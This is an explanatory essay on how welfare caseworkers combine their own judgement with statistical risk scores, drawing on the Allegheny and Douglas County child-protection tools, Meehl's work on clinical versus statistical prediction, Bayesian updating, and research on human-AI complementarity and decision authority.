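# Caseworker judgement and statistical recommendations in welfare decisions

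## How statistical recommendations enter welfare decisions

Welfare agencies have to choose which cases get the most attention. A child protection service chooses which reports of neglect to investigate, an employment service chooses which new jobseekers get intensive help, and a benefits office chooses which claims to check. Caseworkers, the officials who handle individual cases, long based these choices on the file, the conversation and their own experience. Many now also receive a score, a number representing a statistical model's estimate of the chance of a specified event, such as a child's removal from home or a year without work. An agency's rules may attach an action to the score, such as "investigate" or "offer intensive support". That action is the recommendation, and a decision that departs from it is an override.

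Employment services were early users of statistical recommendations. *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) dates the first projects to the early 1990s. In child protection, most US states have relied on checklists that caseworkers fill in by hand, and models that run on administrative records are newer. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), 11 states were using algorithmic tools. The best documented is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Pittsburgh is located, has used since August 2016.

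### One report, from phone call to decision

Suppose a school counsellor phones the county's hotline about two siblings, a nine-year-old boy and a five-year-old girl. They arrive at school hungry, they have worn the same clothes all week, and the boy has mentioned that his mother sleeps through most afternoons. The counsellor adds that a grandmother seems to have moved in a few days ago.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes what happens next. The call screener decides which part of state law covers the allegation. Abuse and severe neglect require an investigation within 24 hours, regardless of any model's prediction. The counsellor has described something milder, so the county can either send the report on for investigation ("screen in") or close it without one ("screen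 out"). The screener runs the tool only after she has gathered more information, looked up the family's history with county services, and rated risk and safety by hand.

The software collects records on everyone named in the report. For this family it might find an earlier report from eight months ago, a month the mother spent in the county jail two years ago, and a birth record showing that Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the girl's delivery. A screener could look up much of this herself, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the records are condensed into one number because they run to hundreds of data elements. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) notes that about 10 percent of incoming reports in April 2017 got no score because the county held nothing beyond basic demographic details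 on anyone involved.

Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, where each step covers five percent of cases and 20 marks the highest predicted risk. If the boy scores 13 and the girl 16, the screener sees only the 16, on a coloured bar running from green to red, with no recommendation. If the girl had scored 18, the screener would have seen a label instead of a number. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that for scores of 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 in the household, the screen reads "high-risk protocol" and the software preselects an investigation. For scores of 1 to 12 it preselects closure, provided every child is at least seven, so this household cannot get the low-risk default because the girl is five.

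Other agencies show workers more information. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers saw every child's score, with the highest one emphasised, beside a chart of how often children at each score entered foster care within two years. Workers can use the chart to interpret a score as a frequency, which they can't do with a score of 16 alone.

The screener then makes her own suggestion, and the supervisor decides whether to open an investigation, weighing the caller's details, the screener's view and the score. Investigators never learn the score.

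### Jobseekers and benefit claims

Jobseeker profiling starts when someone registers as unemployed. Körtner and Bonoli describe models that estimate the risk of long-term unemployment from education, job history, occupation and demographic data, sometimes with a questionnaire about skills and behaviour. Employment services have defined "long-term" as anything from 6 to 26 months, most often 12. The caseworker may treat the score as one consideration among several, or the agency may use a threshold to sort people into high-risk and low-risk groups so that the high-risk group gets help early. Caseworkers can usually talk to the jobseeker, whereas hotline screeners cannot talk to the family. But a caseworker cannot tell from a high risk score which training course, if any, would help the person find work sooner, because predicting that takes a different kind of model.

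Benefit checks may begin before the agency has had any contact about the case. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a risk profile that rated students for the chance that they were improperly receiving a college grant, based on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. The formula adds the factors for age and distance, then multiplies the sum by a factor for education, which is 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels and 1.0 for higher professional education. If the age and distance factors add up to 70, a student at the lowest vocational levels scores 84 and falls into the "very high risk" category, which starts at 80. A student of the same age and distance in higher professional education scores 70 and is rated "high risk". An official who opens the file has no caller's account to compare with the score and will learn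 anything more only from the check itself.

### How such a model is made

An agency can write a formula down as a rule or have a computer estimate one from past cases. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) document in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they used past cases to estimate the formula for the tool's second version, which replaced the first at the end of 2018.

The researchers started with 82,211 records, one per child per report, from April 2010 to July 2014. They kept the 45,801 in which the county had investigated, because they wanted to estimate the chance that a child would be removed from home if the county investigated, which they couldn't observe for reports the county had closed. To each record they added 451 features, which are facts coded as numbers, such as the number of reports about the child in the past 90 or 365 days, the number of months a parent had spent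 in jail in the past year, and the mother's age when the child was born.

The model's target outcome, the recorded event it is trained to predict, is a court-ordered removal from home within two years. The first version had a second target, a new report after the county closed the old one, but the developers dropped it. High scores on it could reflect custody disputes in which people keep calling about the same issue, and reporting was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process. Removal is still a stand-in for harm, because it records a court's decision about a family and misses abuse that nobody discovers. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "harm", which is what the county cares about, although the model predicts removal.

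The developers tested how far the two differ by linking scores to hospital records. Children in the high-risk group had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital encounter for injury. The developers used cancer as a placebo outcome because a maltreatment score should not predict it. Across all children, the association with cancer was too weak to distinguish from chance. Among non-Black children, however, the high-risk group had 1.68 times the odds of cancer, so the result is less clear than the developers' summary suggests. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports a different complaint from a series of design workshops and reviews, that any target of this sort directs attention to a family's problems and leaves out its strengths.

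Fitting the model means finding the weights on the features that best reproduce what happened in the past cases. In logistic regression, which Körtner and Bonoli found to be the usual choice for jobseekers, the predicted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where each x is a feature and each b its weight. With invented numbers: let b₀ be −3, let each earlier report add 0.5, and let a parent's recent jail stay add 0.8. A child with two earlier reports and a jailed parent gets −3 + 1.0 + 0.8 = −1.2, which gives a probability of about 23 percent. Without the jail stay it is 12 percent. None of this means that jail caused anything, only that the two went together in the old records. The Allegheny developers used a relative of this method called LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. It kept 126 of the 451 features. Ranking the predictions and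 cutting them into twenty equal bands produces the score, so a 16 does not mean an 80 percent chance of anything.

Finally, the agency chooses the threshold. For the first version, the county set it to capture as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment. The flagged group made up about a quarter of all reports and included 49 percent of those children. In 2019, the low-risk rule required a score below 11 and children aged 12 or over. By 2024, households with a score of 12 and children as young as seven qualified. A household with a score of 12 and children aged eight and ten would therefore have received no recommendation in 2019 but a recommendation to close in 2024. *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's critical audit of the tool, treats such design choices as policy decisions, which seems right for thresholds.

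### What AUC measures

Developers usually report a model's accuracy as its area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it.

In a hypothetical group of five children, courts later removed two, whose scores were 18 and 11. The other three, with scores of 6, 9 and 12, stayed at home. Pairing each removed child with each child who stayed at home gives six pairs. The 18 is higher than all three scores in the second group, and the 11 is higher than the 6 and the 9 but lower than the 12. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half. Flipping a coin to order each pair would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering would give 1.

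The second version of the Allegheny tool reached 0.76 on cases that the developers had held back from the fitting. For the first version they had reported 0.77 to 0.78, but some siblings had fallen on opposite sides of the split between fitting and test cases, so the developers were partly testing the model on families they had used to fit it. The corrected figure was 0.70.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks children by risk, so halving every child's predicted probability would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't measure how often flagged cases turn out as predicted. Of the reports that scored 20 on the second version, for example, about 55 percent led to a removal within two years.

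### Three kinds of outside information

Outside information is anything relevant to the decision that the caseworker knows or could find out but the model does not receive. It takes three forms in the counsellor's report, and these need different remedies.

Some of the information the model lacks is in the agency's own files. The screener types up the call, but the model receives only the category "neglect", without the details about the hunger and the sleeping mother. The first version of the tool did not receive even the category. This gap is common. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 publications on models for US child welfare and reports that most left out caseworkers' perspectives, including case notes. An agency could close the gap by feeding more of the file into the model, so what the model lacks depends partly on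 how much effort the developers make.

The screener also knows things that no extra data feed would pick up, because nobody has written them down. Perhaps she has taken calls from this counsellor for years and knows that he does not phone lightly, or perhaps he hesitated when she asked about the mother. She might struggle to put some of this into words.

Some decisions depend on facts that no one at the agency has yet, such as whether a grandmother has moved in for good and whether she cooks, so someone has to ask. In Allegheny, screeners can request a field screen whenever they want to know more. Staff then check on the child's safety before deciding whether a full investigation is warranted. Agencies can also build questions into the score. The VI-SPDAT, for example, is an assessment that scores people's own answers in an interview. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities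 in Housing* (2024) describes how Allegheny's housing services developed a model that uses county records rather than interview answers. Using records spares people the questions but misses anything that only they could have told the agency.

### Four arrangements of authority

What a caseworker can do with outside information depends on the rules around the score.

In the loosest arrangement, the agency only shows the decision-maker a score, which they can ignore without consequence. This rule covered 72 percent of Allegheny reports in 2019, which came with a score and, in the developers' words, "full discretion and no policy recommendation".

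In a default with reasons, the software selects an answer, and the caseworker can change it with a little extra work, by writing down why. An employment counsellor, for example, might have to type two lines on why a "low-risk" jobseeker is getting a training place.

When an override needs a supervisor's approval, the person who heard the call has to persuade someone who did not. Under Allegheny's high-risk protocol, only a supervisor can overturn the default, and must justify doing so in writing. A rule's name is a poor guide to how binding it is. Allegheny's first version called its top category "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could override it, and in the first full year the county investigated only 63 percent of the reports in that category.

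Finally, the tool's recommendation can be binding. Information from outside the model then affects the decision only if it changes one of the model's inputs or if someone appeals afterwards. In child protection, a binding tool would automatically screen children in for investigation based on their scores. Allegheny County wanted a score to use alongside clinical judgement, and the tool's developers write that they never meant the algorithm to replace human decisions. The county's only truly binding rule is a statutory requirement to investigate alleged abuse and severe neglect, which doesn't depend on a score.

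### Street-level discretion

Three of these four arrangements leave the caseworker some discretion. The classic account of that discretion is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who face more people than they have time for and situations that no rulebook fully anticipates. They have to decide how the rules apply, and their decisions together become the policy that citizens experience.

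The case for this discretion is that it fits the decision to the person. If the grandmother is feeding the children, an investigation may frighten a family that is already recovering, and no rule written in advance mentions her. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of a child welfare agency, describes caseworkers continually balancing people's individual needs against policymakers' demands. Someone has to do this, and the caseworker has at least met the family or heard the call.

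Two caseworkers may treat the same family differently. Before Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, screeners could already consult the county's records, but nothing ensured that they gave a fact the same weight each time. A father's recent arrest might count in one child's case and go unnoticed in another's. When the developers used the model to score old reports, they found that screeners had sent 48 percent of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Of the lowest-risk reports investigated, one percent led to a removal within two years. Some of these decisions may reflect good judgement, since screeners had information from the calls that the model lacked, and an investigation can bring a family help without a removal. Good judgement probably doesn't explain all of them.

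Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. Before the county began using the tool, it investigated the highest-risk reports about Black children at a rate 10.6 percentage points higher than those about white children. Prejudice would produce a gap of that size between reports with similar scores, but differences in what the callers said could too, because the scores don't include information from the calls.

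## When outside information justifies departing from a recommendation

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. An expert can weigh the facts in their head, or a formula can combine them the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in essentially all of them.

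Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that he broke his leg this morning. Anyone sensible would disregard the prediction. The injury is easy to verify and makes the trip very unlikely, and it is so rare that the formula's past cases could not have shown how much weight to give it. A child protection screener has similar grounds for setting aside a score when she discovers that the county has confused two families with the same surname, so the records behind the score belong to the wrong family.

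### Why people find too many broken legs

Meehl accepted that broken-leg cases exist but thought experts would see far more of them than there are. Every life has unusual details, so a person who wants a reason to treat a case as special can usually find one. Most of these details have only a weak or unknown link to the outcome. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula make more mistaken exceptions than correct ones.

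Because real exceptions are rare, a caseworker can do more harm than good by departing from the formula, even if she spots every one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 20 contain a true broken leg that makes the formula's recommendation wrong. A caseworker spots all 20 but also wrongly sees a broken leg in 100 of the other 980. If the formula is right in 80 of those 100, overriding it worsens 80 decisions and improves 40: the 20 with true broken legs and 20 that she corrects by luck. To do more good than harm, she would have to keep her false alarms to 33 or fewer, about 3 percent of the ordinary cases.

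Experts can have more information than a formula and still predict no better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 study that compared college counsellors with an equation in predicting new students' grades. The equation used only an aptitude test and the high school record. The counsellors had both of those, along with further tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, notes from a preliminary interview, and their own interview with the student. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

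Grove and Meehl also summarise 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the expert. The experts had extra information in most of the studies, and neither experience nor training made much difference to how well they did. A later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, by Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006), found a smaller advantage for formulas, of 13 percent in its most stringent sample.

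Two features of this evidence limit what it implies for welfare agencies. Grove and Meehl left out studies in which the human judge and the statistical method each had information the other lacked, as is arguably true in Allegheny County, where the screener hears the call and the model combines more records than she could read. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) also offers a modern theoretical justification for Meehl's result and stresses that it requires a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Those conditions hold for predicting whether a court will remove a child within two years, but not for working out what the family needs.

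### How far a new fact should move the risk

Most outside information is weaker than a broken leg, so the caseworker needs a way to decide how much it should count. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, provides one. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio.

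The likelihood ratio is how common the finding is among cases that end in harm, divided by how common it is among cases that don't.

Suppose a family's score implies a 14 percent risk of serious harm to a child and the agency acts at 30 percent. The recommendation is to leave the family alone. A caseworker then interviews the mother and learns that she has started using heroin again. Suppose this finding is four times as likely in cases involving serious harm as in other cases. The odds of harm before the interview are 14/86, or 0.163. Multiplying by 4 gives 0.651, which converts to a risk of about 39 percent. That is above the agency's threshold, so the caseworker should override the recommendation.

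The 30 percent threshold makes sense if the agency regards missing a harmful case as 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as intervening in a harmless one. Given that threshold, overriding the recommendation for a family at 14 percent requires a finding with a likelihood ratio above 2.6. For a family at 28 percent, the ratio only has to exceed 1.1. An override therefore requires much weaker evidence when the score is close to the threshold than when it is far from it.

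Reassuring information can justify a departure in the same way. Suppose a family's score implies a 35 percent risk and the caseworker learns that a grandmother lives in the home. If live-in grandmothers are half as common in harmful cases as in others, the risk falls to about 21 percent and the caseworker can close the case. A true broken leg is a fact whose likelihood ratio is so extreme that the starting score hardly matters.

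### Counting the same evidence twice

In the heroin example, the caseworker could count the same evidence twice. The score already reflects the family's records, which may contain traces of the same drug problem, such as a recent stay in a treatment clinic. The caseworker should therefore ask how much more common the finding is in harmful cases than in others among families with similar records. If the clinic record has already doubled the odds behind the 14 percent estimate, the finding's likelihood ratio beyond the score is 2 instead of 4. The odds then rise to 0.326 and the risk to about 25 percent, which is below the threshold, so the override would be a mistake.

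The caseworker has heard something true and important in both versions. In the second, the score already includes half of what she heard, so she counts that half twice. She cannot detect this from the interview alone and has to know what went into the score.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of correlation neglect, the mistake of combining one's own information with an AI system's prediction as if the two were independent, when both draw on a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI system's clues that the person already has. At λ = 0 everything in the prediction is new to her, and at λ = 1 the prediction rests entirely on clues she already has.

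The model measures the quality of each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a higher number is better. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the caseworker's own information and a that of the prediction. If T = p + h + a, the average squared error of the caseworker who uses the prediction is

1/T + 2λa/T².

The first term is the error the caseworker would make if the sources were independent. The second is the error added by their overlap. Without the prediction, her error is 1/(p + h), and the prediction's error on its own is 1/(p + a).

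Complementarity, in which the two together do better than either alone, requires the combined error to be the smallest of the three. That gives two conditions. The caseworker with the prediction beats the caseworker without it when

a > (p + h)(2λ − 1),

which always holds if the overlap is below one half. She beats the prediction on its own when

2λa(p + a) < h(p + h + a),

which fails once the prediction is precise enough. Both conditions can hold together only if λ is below 1/2 + h/(2(p + h)). With p and h both set to 1, that limit is 0.75. Here is what the formulas give for an overlap of 0.6:

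| Precision of the prediction | Error of caseworker alone | Error of prediction alone | Error of caseworker using the prediction | Smallest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Caseworker alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | Caseworker using the prediction |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | Prediction alone |

In the first row, a weak but informative prediction makes the caseworker's judgements slightly worse, because most of it repeats what she already knew and she treats the repetition as confirmation. In the last row, she does better than before but worse than the prediction would have done alone, because she double counts the information she already had.

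Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI systems improve, but this assumes that people never learn to discount the overlap between the prediction and their own information. In their model, a person who combines the sources correctly never does worse for having the prediction, and she always improves on it if she has information of her own. The model also concerns estimates of a quantity under squared error, whereas a screener makes a yes-or-no decision, and they did not measure λ in a welfare office. The model is most useful for identifying which facts an agency would need to find out.

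Independent sources can be far more informative together than separately. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent, compared with 83.1 percent if both flag the patient. Deaths from maltreatment are also rare, so a high score and an alarming phone call could together justify action that neither would justify alone, provided that the caller isn't describing events already in the records.

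### When the caseworker doesn't know how good the score is

The calculations so far assume that the caseworker knows how reliable the score is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, drop that assumption. Their decision-maker believes only that the AI prediction has some positive relationship with the truth, and wants a way of using it that is sure to help however reliable it is.

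If a caseworker knew how the prediction, her own judgement and the truth were related, she could use any new information in the prediction. Without that knowledge, whether she can safely use it depends mostly on whether she and the AI system tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are unrelated or run in opposite directions, she can safely move her estimate a little towards whatever the prediction adds to her own view. If they tend to err together, the more closely their errors match, the more accurate the system must be, or the less accurate her own judgement, for the move to be a guaranteed improvement. Byun and Wilder compared people with large language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that they did tend to err together. The same may be true of caseworkers and models built on administrative records, since a family that hides its problems from the county's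 services may also hide them from a visiting caseworker.

Agencies can reduce this uncertainty with a chart like the one in the *Better Together?* experiment, which shows the caseworker a starting probability but not which facts produced it.

To judge whether a score already reflects what she has learned, a screener needs to see its inputs. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that a model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has all the model's inputs, since the prediction is calculated from them. No real screener is in that position, so scores remain useful. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an intermediate option, in which an algorithm selects a few facts about each case to show instead of a score. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis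 and St Paul, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also beat showing all 43 facts, because the simulated readers drew misleading inferences from some of the extra ones. Since the readers were simulated, the result doesn't establish that caseworkers would respond in the same way. Still, a screener who sees "mother, clinic stay, March" may notice that the caller's story about drugs isn't new.

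### High risk and large benefit

A caseworker can agree entirely with a score and still have good reason to depart from the recommendation based on it. The score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, but the decision should depend on how much the agency's action would change that likelihood.

Suppose two families need the one remaining place on a family support programme. The first family has a 40 percent risk of serious harm without help and 38 percent with it. The second has a 20 percent risk without help and 10 percent with it. A rule that serves the highest risk first would give the place to the first family. If the agency had 100 families of each kind and 100 places, following that rule would prevent two cases of harm on average, while giving the places to the second group would prevent ten.

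More data or a better algorithm would not fix this ranking, because the risk figures in the example are already exactly right. The score ranks families by risk, but the agency needs to rank them by how much help would reduce that risk. To do this, it must estimate two risks for each family, one with help and one without, and take the difference. Its records contain only the outcome that followed the action it took, so the other estimate has to come from an experiment or from a careful comparison with similar families. The Allegheny developers estimated the chance of removal *if the county investigated*, which is at most one of the two estimates needed.

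Outside information may be most useful when it bears on what help would achieve, rather than on the level of risk. If a mother says she would accept a place in a treatment programme tomorrow, the estimated risk might hardly change, but the expected benefit of giving her the place could change greatly. An employment counsellor may know that a jobseeker with a low-risk score needs only a forklift licence to take a job that an employer has already offered him. In both cases, a sensible override depends on what the help would do, and the caseworker should record that as the reason. Otherwise a later reviewer will see a low-risk jobseeker in a training place and conclude that the counsellor misjudged the risk.

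Caseworkers' beliefs about what helps their clients also deserve some suspicion, because a counsellor who sends a man on a course and sees him find work never learns whether he would have found it anyway. Ranking cases purely by expected improvement may also be unacceptable when a child is in immediate danger, because the law can require the agency to act regardless of how much improvement it expects.

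### A test for outside information

An agency cannot tell whether its caseworkers have any useful outside information by comparing their accuracy with the model's. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) show why with a simple example in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. An outcome depends on a recorded factor and an unrecorded one. The algorithm uses the recorded factor perfectly. The expert has access to both but notices only whether each is above or below average, and she is inconsistent from day to day. She can easily be less accurate than the algorithm while still having information that no algorithm could extract from the records.

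Their test looks for that information directly, by asking whether the expert's judgement predicts the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts. In symbols, the hypothesis under test is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ the expert's judgement and X the inputs available to the model. It means that once X is known, the judgement carries no further information about the outcome.

The procedure sorts cases into pairs whose records are as close to identical as possible, then measures the error in the expert's judgements against the outcomes across all the pairs. Next, it randomly swaps or keeps the two judgements in each pair, with equal probability, and measures the error again, repeating this many times. If the expert's judgements contain nothing beyond the records, swapping them between matching cases should make no systematic difference to the error. If her real judgements fit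 the outcomes better than almost all the shuffled versions, she was probably using something the records lack.

Suppose there are ten pairs of families with identical records. In each pair, a child in one family later came to harm, and the caseworker had flagged exactly one of the two families as dangerous. Guessing would pick the right family in five pairs on average. If the caseworker was right in nine, the probability of doing at least as well by guessing is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent.

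Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions reflected information the score missed. An agency that looked only at accuracy might have automated the decision and lost that information.

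A pass shows that there is something to gain from the caseworkers' judgements, which Alur and colleagues describe as a necessary condition for complementarity. It doesn't show that caseworkers' overrides improve decisions, since they might have good information and overreact to it, as in the heroin example. The test also assesses all the judgements together, so a team could pass because of one perceptive screener even if the others add nothing.

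Imperfect matching can produce a false pass. If the two families in a pair have slightly different records and the caseworker responded to that difference, she may appear to have used outside information when she used only the file. An agency can also match families on the score alone, but then a pass may mean only that caseworkers read the records better than the model does, in which case the remedy would be a better model.

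Child protection poses a harder problem, because a caseworker's judgement can cause the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose a screener picks one of two identical families at random for investigation, and the investigator finds neglect that leads to a removal. The other family has the same problems, but nobody investigates it. The screener's choice predicts removal even though she had no information that distinguished the families. To use the test properly, an agency needs an outcome that it would observe whichever way the caseworker decided, or judgements that caseworkers recorded but did not act on.

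Even full complementarity is a modest achievement in some respects. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that an organisation can establish it only once outcomes are known, so it offers no guidance on the case at hand. A poor caseworker and a poor model can meet the standard by performing slightly better together than either does alone. An average gain can also hide losses for a particular group, and the usual definition ignores the time needed to achieve the gain. An hour of interviewing per report may not be worthwhile if it prevents one error in a thousand.

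### Who should have the last word

The caseworker often has to seek out outside information, which the discussion so far has assumed she already has. Whether she seeks it out depends partly on who makes the decision.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the power to settle the decision in practice. A boss with the formal right will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority. But the more often the boss overrules the subordinate, the less reason she has to find anything out. Giving her the formal right strengthens her motive to investigate, but she may then choose what suits her when her aims differ from the boss's.

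A binding recommendation can remove a caseworker's reason to look for outside information. Suppose a phone call to a child's school takes 20 minutes, and one call in ten turns up a fact that would change the right decision. The caseworker thinks a corrected decision is worth 300 minutes of her time. If she can act on what she learns, a call is worth 30 minutes to her on average, so she makes it. If the recommendation is binding, the call is worth nothing to her. If a supervisor accepts only half of her justified overrides, it is worth 15 minutes, so she still doesn't call. The agency would then find that its caseworkers rarely offered a good reason to override, and might take this as proof that the binding rule was right.

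Athey, Bryan and Gans apply this argument to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an organisation chooses whether a person or an AI system gets the final say. The AI system's choices follow the organisation's aims more closely, but the person has to be motivated to learn about the options. When the organisation needs that effort, it has more reason to give the person the final say. It may also invest less in making the AI system reliable, because a very reliable system would leave the person with too little to do. The theory applies only when the missing facts are worth the effort of finding them. A benefits office that already has complete records loses little by requiring its officials to follow the recommendation.

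The argument against giving caseworkers this authority is that it also lets in their errors. In the second version of the heroin example, the correct likelihood ratio was 2, which put the risk at 25 percent, and the right decision was to leave the family alone. A caseworker who overstates the finding by a third puts the risk just above 30 percent and intervenes. If some colleagues overstate such findings and others understate them, the family's outcome depends on who is on shift. These errors don't cancel out, because investigating one family needlessly doesn't protect another whose danger went unnoticed. If caseworkers overstate findings mainly for poor or Black families, the harm falls repeatedly on the same people. More effort won't fix this, since a biased interviewer can collect more facts and misread them all in the same direction.

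Whether to limit discretion therefore depends on whether the information caseworkers find improves decisions more than their noise and bias harm them. Measurements of caseworkers' accuracy and trials of screening tools provide evidence on this, and the answer may differ between kinds of override. An agency could let caseworkers act at once on facts that anyone can check, such as a mistaken identity or a signed job offer, and ask for a second opinion when the reason is an impression. Caseworkers would then still have a reason to phone the school, and the agency would have a check on the judgements to which Meehl's objection most applies.

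## What caseworkers know that the data leave out

Researchers have studied what caseworkers know and how they use it by recording their meetings, shadowing them at work and interviewing them. Recordings show what people said while they were deciding, whereas interviews collect the reasons they give afterwards, when they have had time to revise them. Neither recordings nor interviews show whether the caseworkers were right, because that requires knowing what later happened to the families or jobseekers.

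### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually close record of caseworkers using a score. It analyses transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, in the Denver area of Colorado, reviewed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The county filmed 52 meetings, but 11 recordings were unusable. The filming was part of a randomised trial, so only some of the teams could see a score.

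Like Allegheny's, the county's tool scores each child from 1 to 20 on the chance of being removed from home within two years. It uses 460 facts from child welfare and public benefit records. At the time, a score of 20 meant a 35 percent chance of removal, and scores below 9 meant less than 5 percent. The tool did not use any information from the new report or the parents' criminal records. The score did not commit the team to any action.

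A team spent about three minutes on average reading the family's history, including the parents' court records, then four and a half minutes on the new report and just under three discussing what to do. Teams in the trial's treatment group opened the score only after this discussion. This order keeps the score from influencing the team's initial judgement, but it also gives the team a position to defend.

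When the score supported the team's view, the caseworkers said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated people. One team, torn over a complicated report, opened the score and found an 8, which seemed inconclusive too. A caseworker elsewhere called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children at each score left home, so a team could have decided to investigate whenever that chance was above, say, 10 percent. No team did this, and the caseworkers discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

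Caseworkers often had a score in mind before they saw the actual one, and they expected families with long histories to score high. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed 8 and kept that guess after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad". Caseworkers discussed a score most when it went against such expectations.

### What the teams said the tool was missing

The teams had several kinds of knowledge that the tool lacked:

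| Kind of knowledge | Example from the meetings | What it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the reporter | Teams believed health workers and police officers more readily than young children or adults in the middle of a divorce | Whether the allegation is true |
| Services already in place | The family already had a social worker, or a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor | What an investigation would add |
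| Custody | A team thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent, but the child was staying with a new step-parent | Whose history matters |
| Combinations of circumstances | A parent's regular drinking was not enough for an investigation, but driving the child while drunk was | How dangerous a known problem is |
| Recent triggering events | A divorce, or a parent's decision to stop taking medication | Whether the family's records are out of date |
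| Ordinary family life | Teams had a sense of what is normal for a child of a given age, or for a parent under a given strain | Whether the behaviour is a sign of harm |

The custody example is the closest to Meehl's broken-leg case. Anyone can check where the child sleeps, and if the team was right, the score was based partly on the wrong adult's history.

Services already in place are another good reason to close a report. Teams gave this reason for closing four reports, and state rules allowed them to pass a new concern to a caseworker who was already assessing the family. The score may have been accurate for those families, but a second investigation would have achieved little.

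Some of the teams' arguments relied on facts that were already among the model's inputs. One team closed a report with a score of 19 partly because the family's earlier reports were in the past and the county had already looked into them. But the score already included those reports, weighted by how often such histories preceded a removal. A caseworker who discounts them replaces the model's weighting with her own, and Meehl's evidence suggests that she will usually do worse.

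Another report with a score of 19 concerned suspected neglect. A caseworker argued that the boy was not malnourished, had soap, even if only in small pieces, and had eventually made it home from school. The tool did not use the report, so these details were new information. But they described the boy's situation that week, while the score estimated the chance of removal over two years. The team could have been right that the allegation didn't justify an investigation even if the score was accurate and the family was likely to get into serious trouble later.

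Caseworkers also explained scores by referring to data that the tool didn't use. One thought a score was low because the only thing on record was one drink-driving charge. Another said a family with several criminal matters would have scored 1 without them. The tool had no criminal records, so both explanations were wrong. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the tool used.

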